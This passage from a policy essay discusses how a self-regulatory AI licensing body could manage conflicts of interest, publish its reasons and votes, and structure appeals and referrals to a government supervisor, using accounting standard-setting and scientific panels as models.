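Waiting periods also conflict with secondments, in which a company lends its employees to the body for a time. Thomas wants developers to second engineers to the committees that draft rules, so that the rules keep up with the technology. A one-year ban on returning to a developer would prevent this. The body could exempt seconded engineers from the ban but deny them access to competitors' applications and test results.

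Accounting offers a stricter model. As Gadinis describes, the profession's own bodies founded a committee in 1973 to write international standards, and ran it as a club for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. From 2001 its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and received salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. This is encouraging, though the accounting board writes rules and doesn't decide whether a company may sell a product. It also changed only under pressure from a powerful regulator, and SAFA has no government supervisor to apply similar pressure.

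### Published reasons

If the board had to explain its decisions, outsiders could check whether it treated companies alike. Suppose it refused a startup's model for scoring 62 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, where the limit was 50, and a month later approved a Google model that scored 61. There might be a good reason, such as stronger safeguards around Google's model, but the board would have to give it.

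Members' interests should be public too. Tucker and colleagues compare several scientific bodies, including the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has a committee review them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues favour publication but consider it insufficient without recusal rules and a standing committee on conflicts of interest. They also want scientific panels to publish disagreements. On a licensing board, a member could use a dissenting opinion to warn the supervisor that the majority had ignored a serious risk.

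Nguyen and colleagues would protect secrets by dividing the results into public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. But a public rating alone wouldn't show whether two companies were treated equally. An inspector from outside the board would need to compare the full files and publish a conclusion about fairness. The ratings also need careful wording because, as Tabassi warned on the podcast, the public hears "passed" as "safe".

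Publishing each member's vote could also discourage independent members who hope to work for a developer from voting against it. But secrecy would make biased voting almost impossible to detect. The board could publish its reasons immediately and individual votes after two years, when many members would still be serving.

### Appeals

Under Thomas's plan, a developer could appeal a formal decision to the body's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. That order makes sense if someone other than the board makes the first decision. With the 14-member board, the first appeal would be useless because the same members who refused the licence would hear it. The developer should be able to appeal directly to the supervisor.

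Speed is the main difficulty. Tucker and colleagues point out that the suspension of Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days. An appeal with three stages of 30 days each would take five times as long. The company would at least know the rules and receive reasons, but many developers might prefer to negotiate quickly. A law could keep negotiation from becoming the normal route by giving the supervisor perhaps 15 days to decide, but this would require employing specialists who would sometimes have nothing to review.

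Appeals can correct leniency only if competitors can challenge approvals, which would also give them another way to delay a product. Thomas would let the supervisor act directly against a developer and punish the self-regulatory body for failing to enforce its rules. The supervisor would need to hear about weak decisions to do this, so the board's technical staff could refer a case whenever members approved a model against their advice. The model could stay off the market for up to ten days while the supervisor reviewed the case. Some referrals would prove unnecessary, and each would cost the developer a few days of sales.
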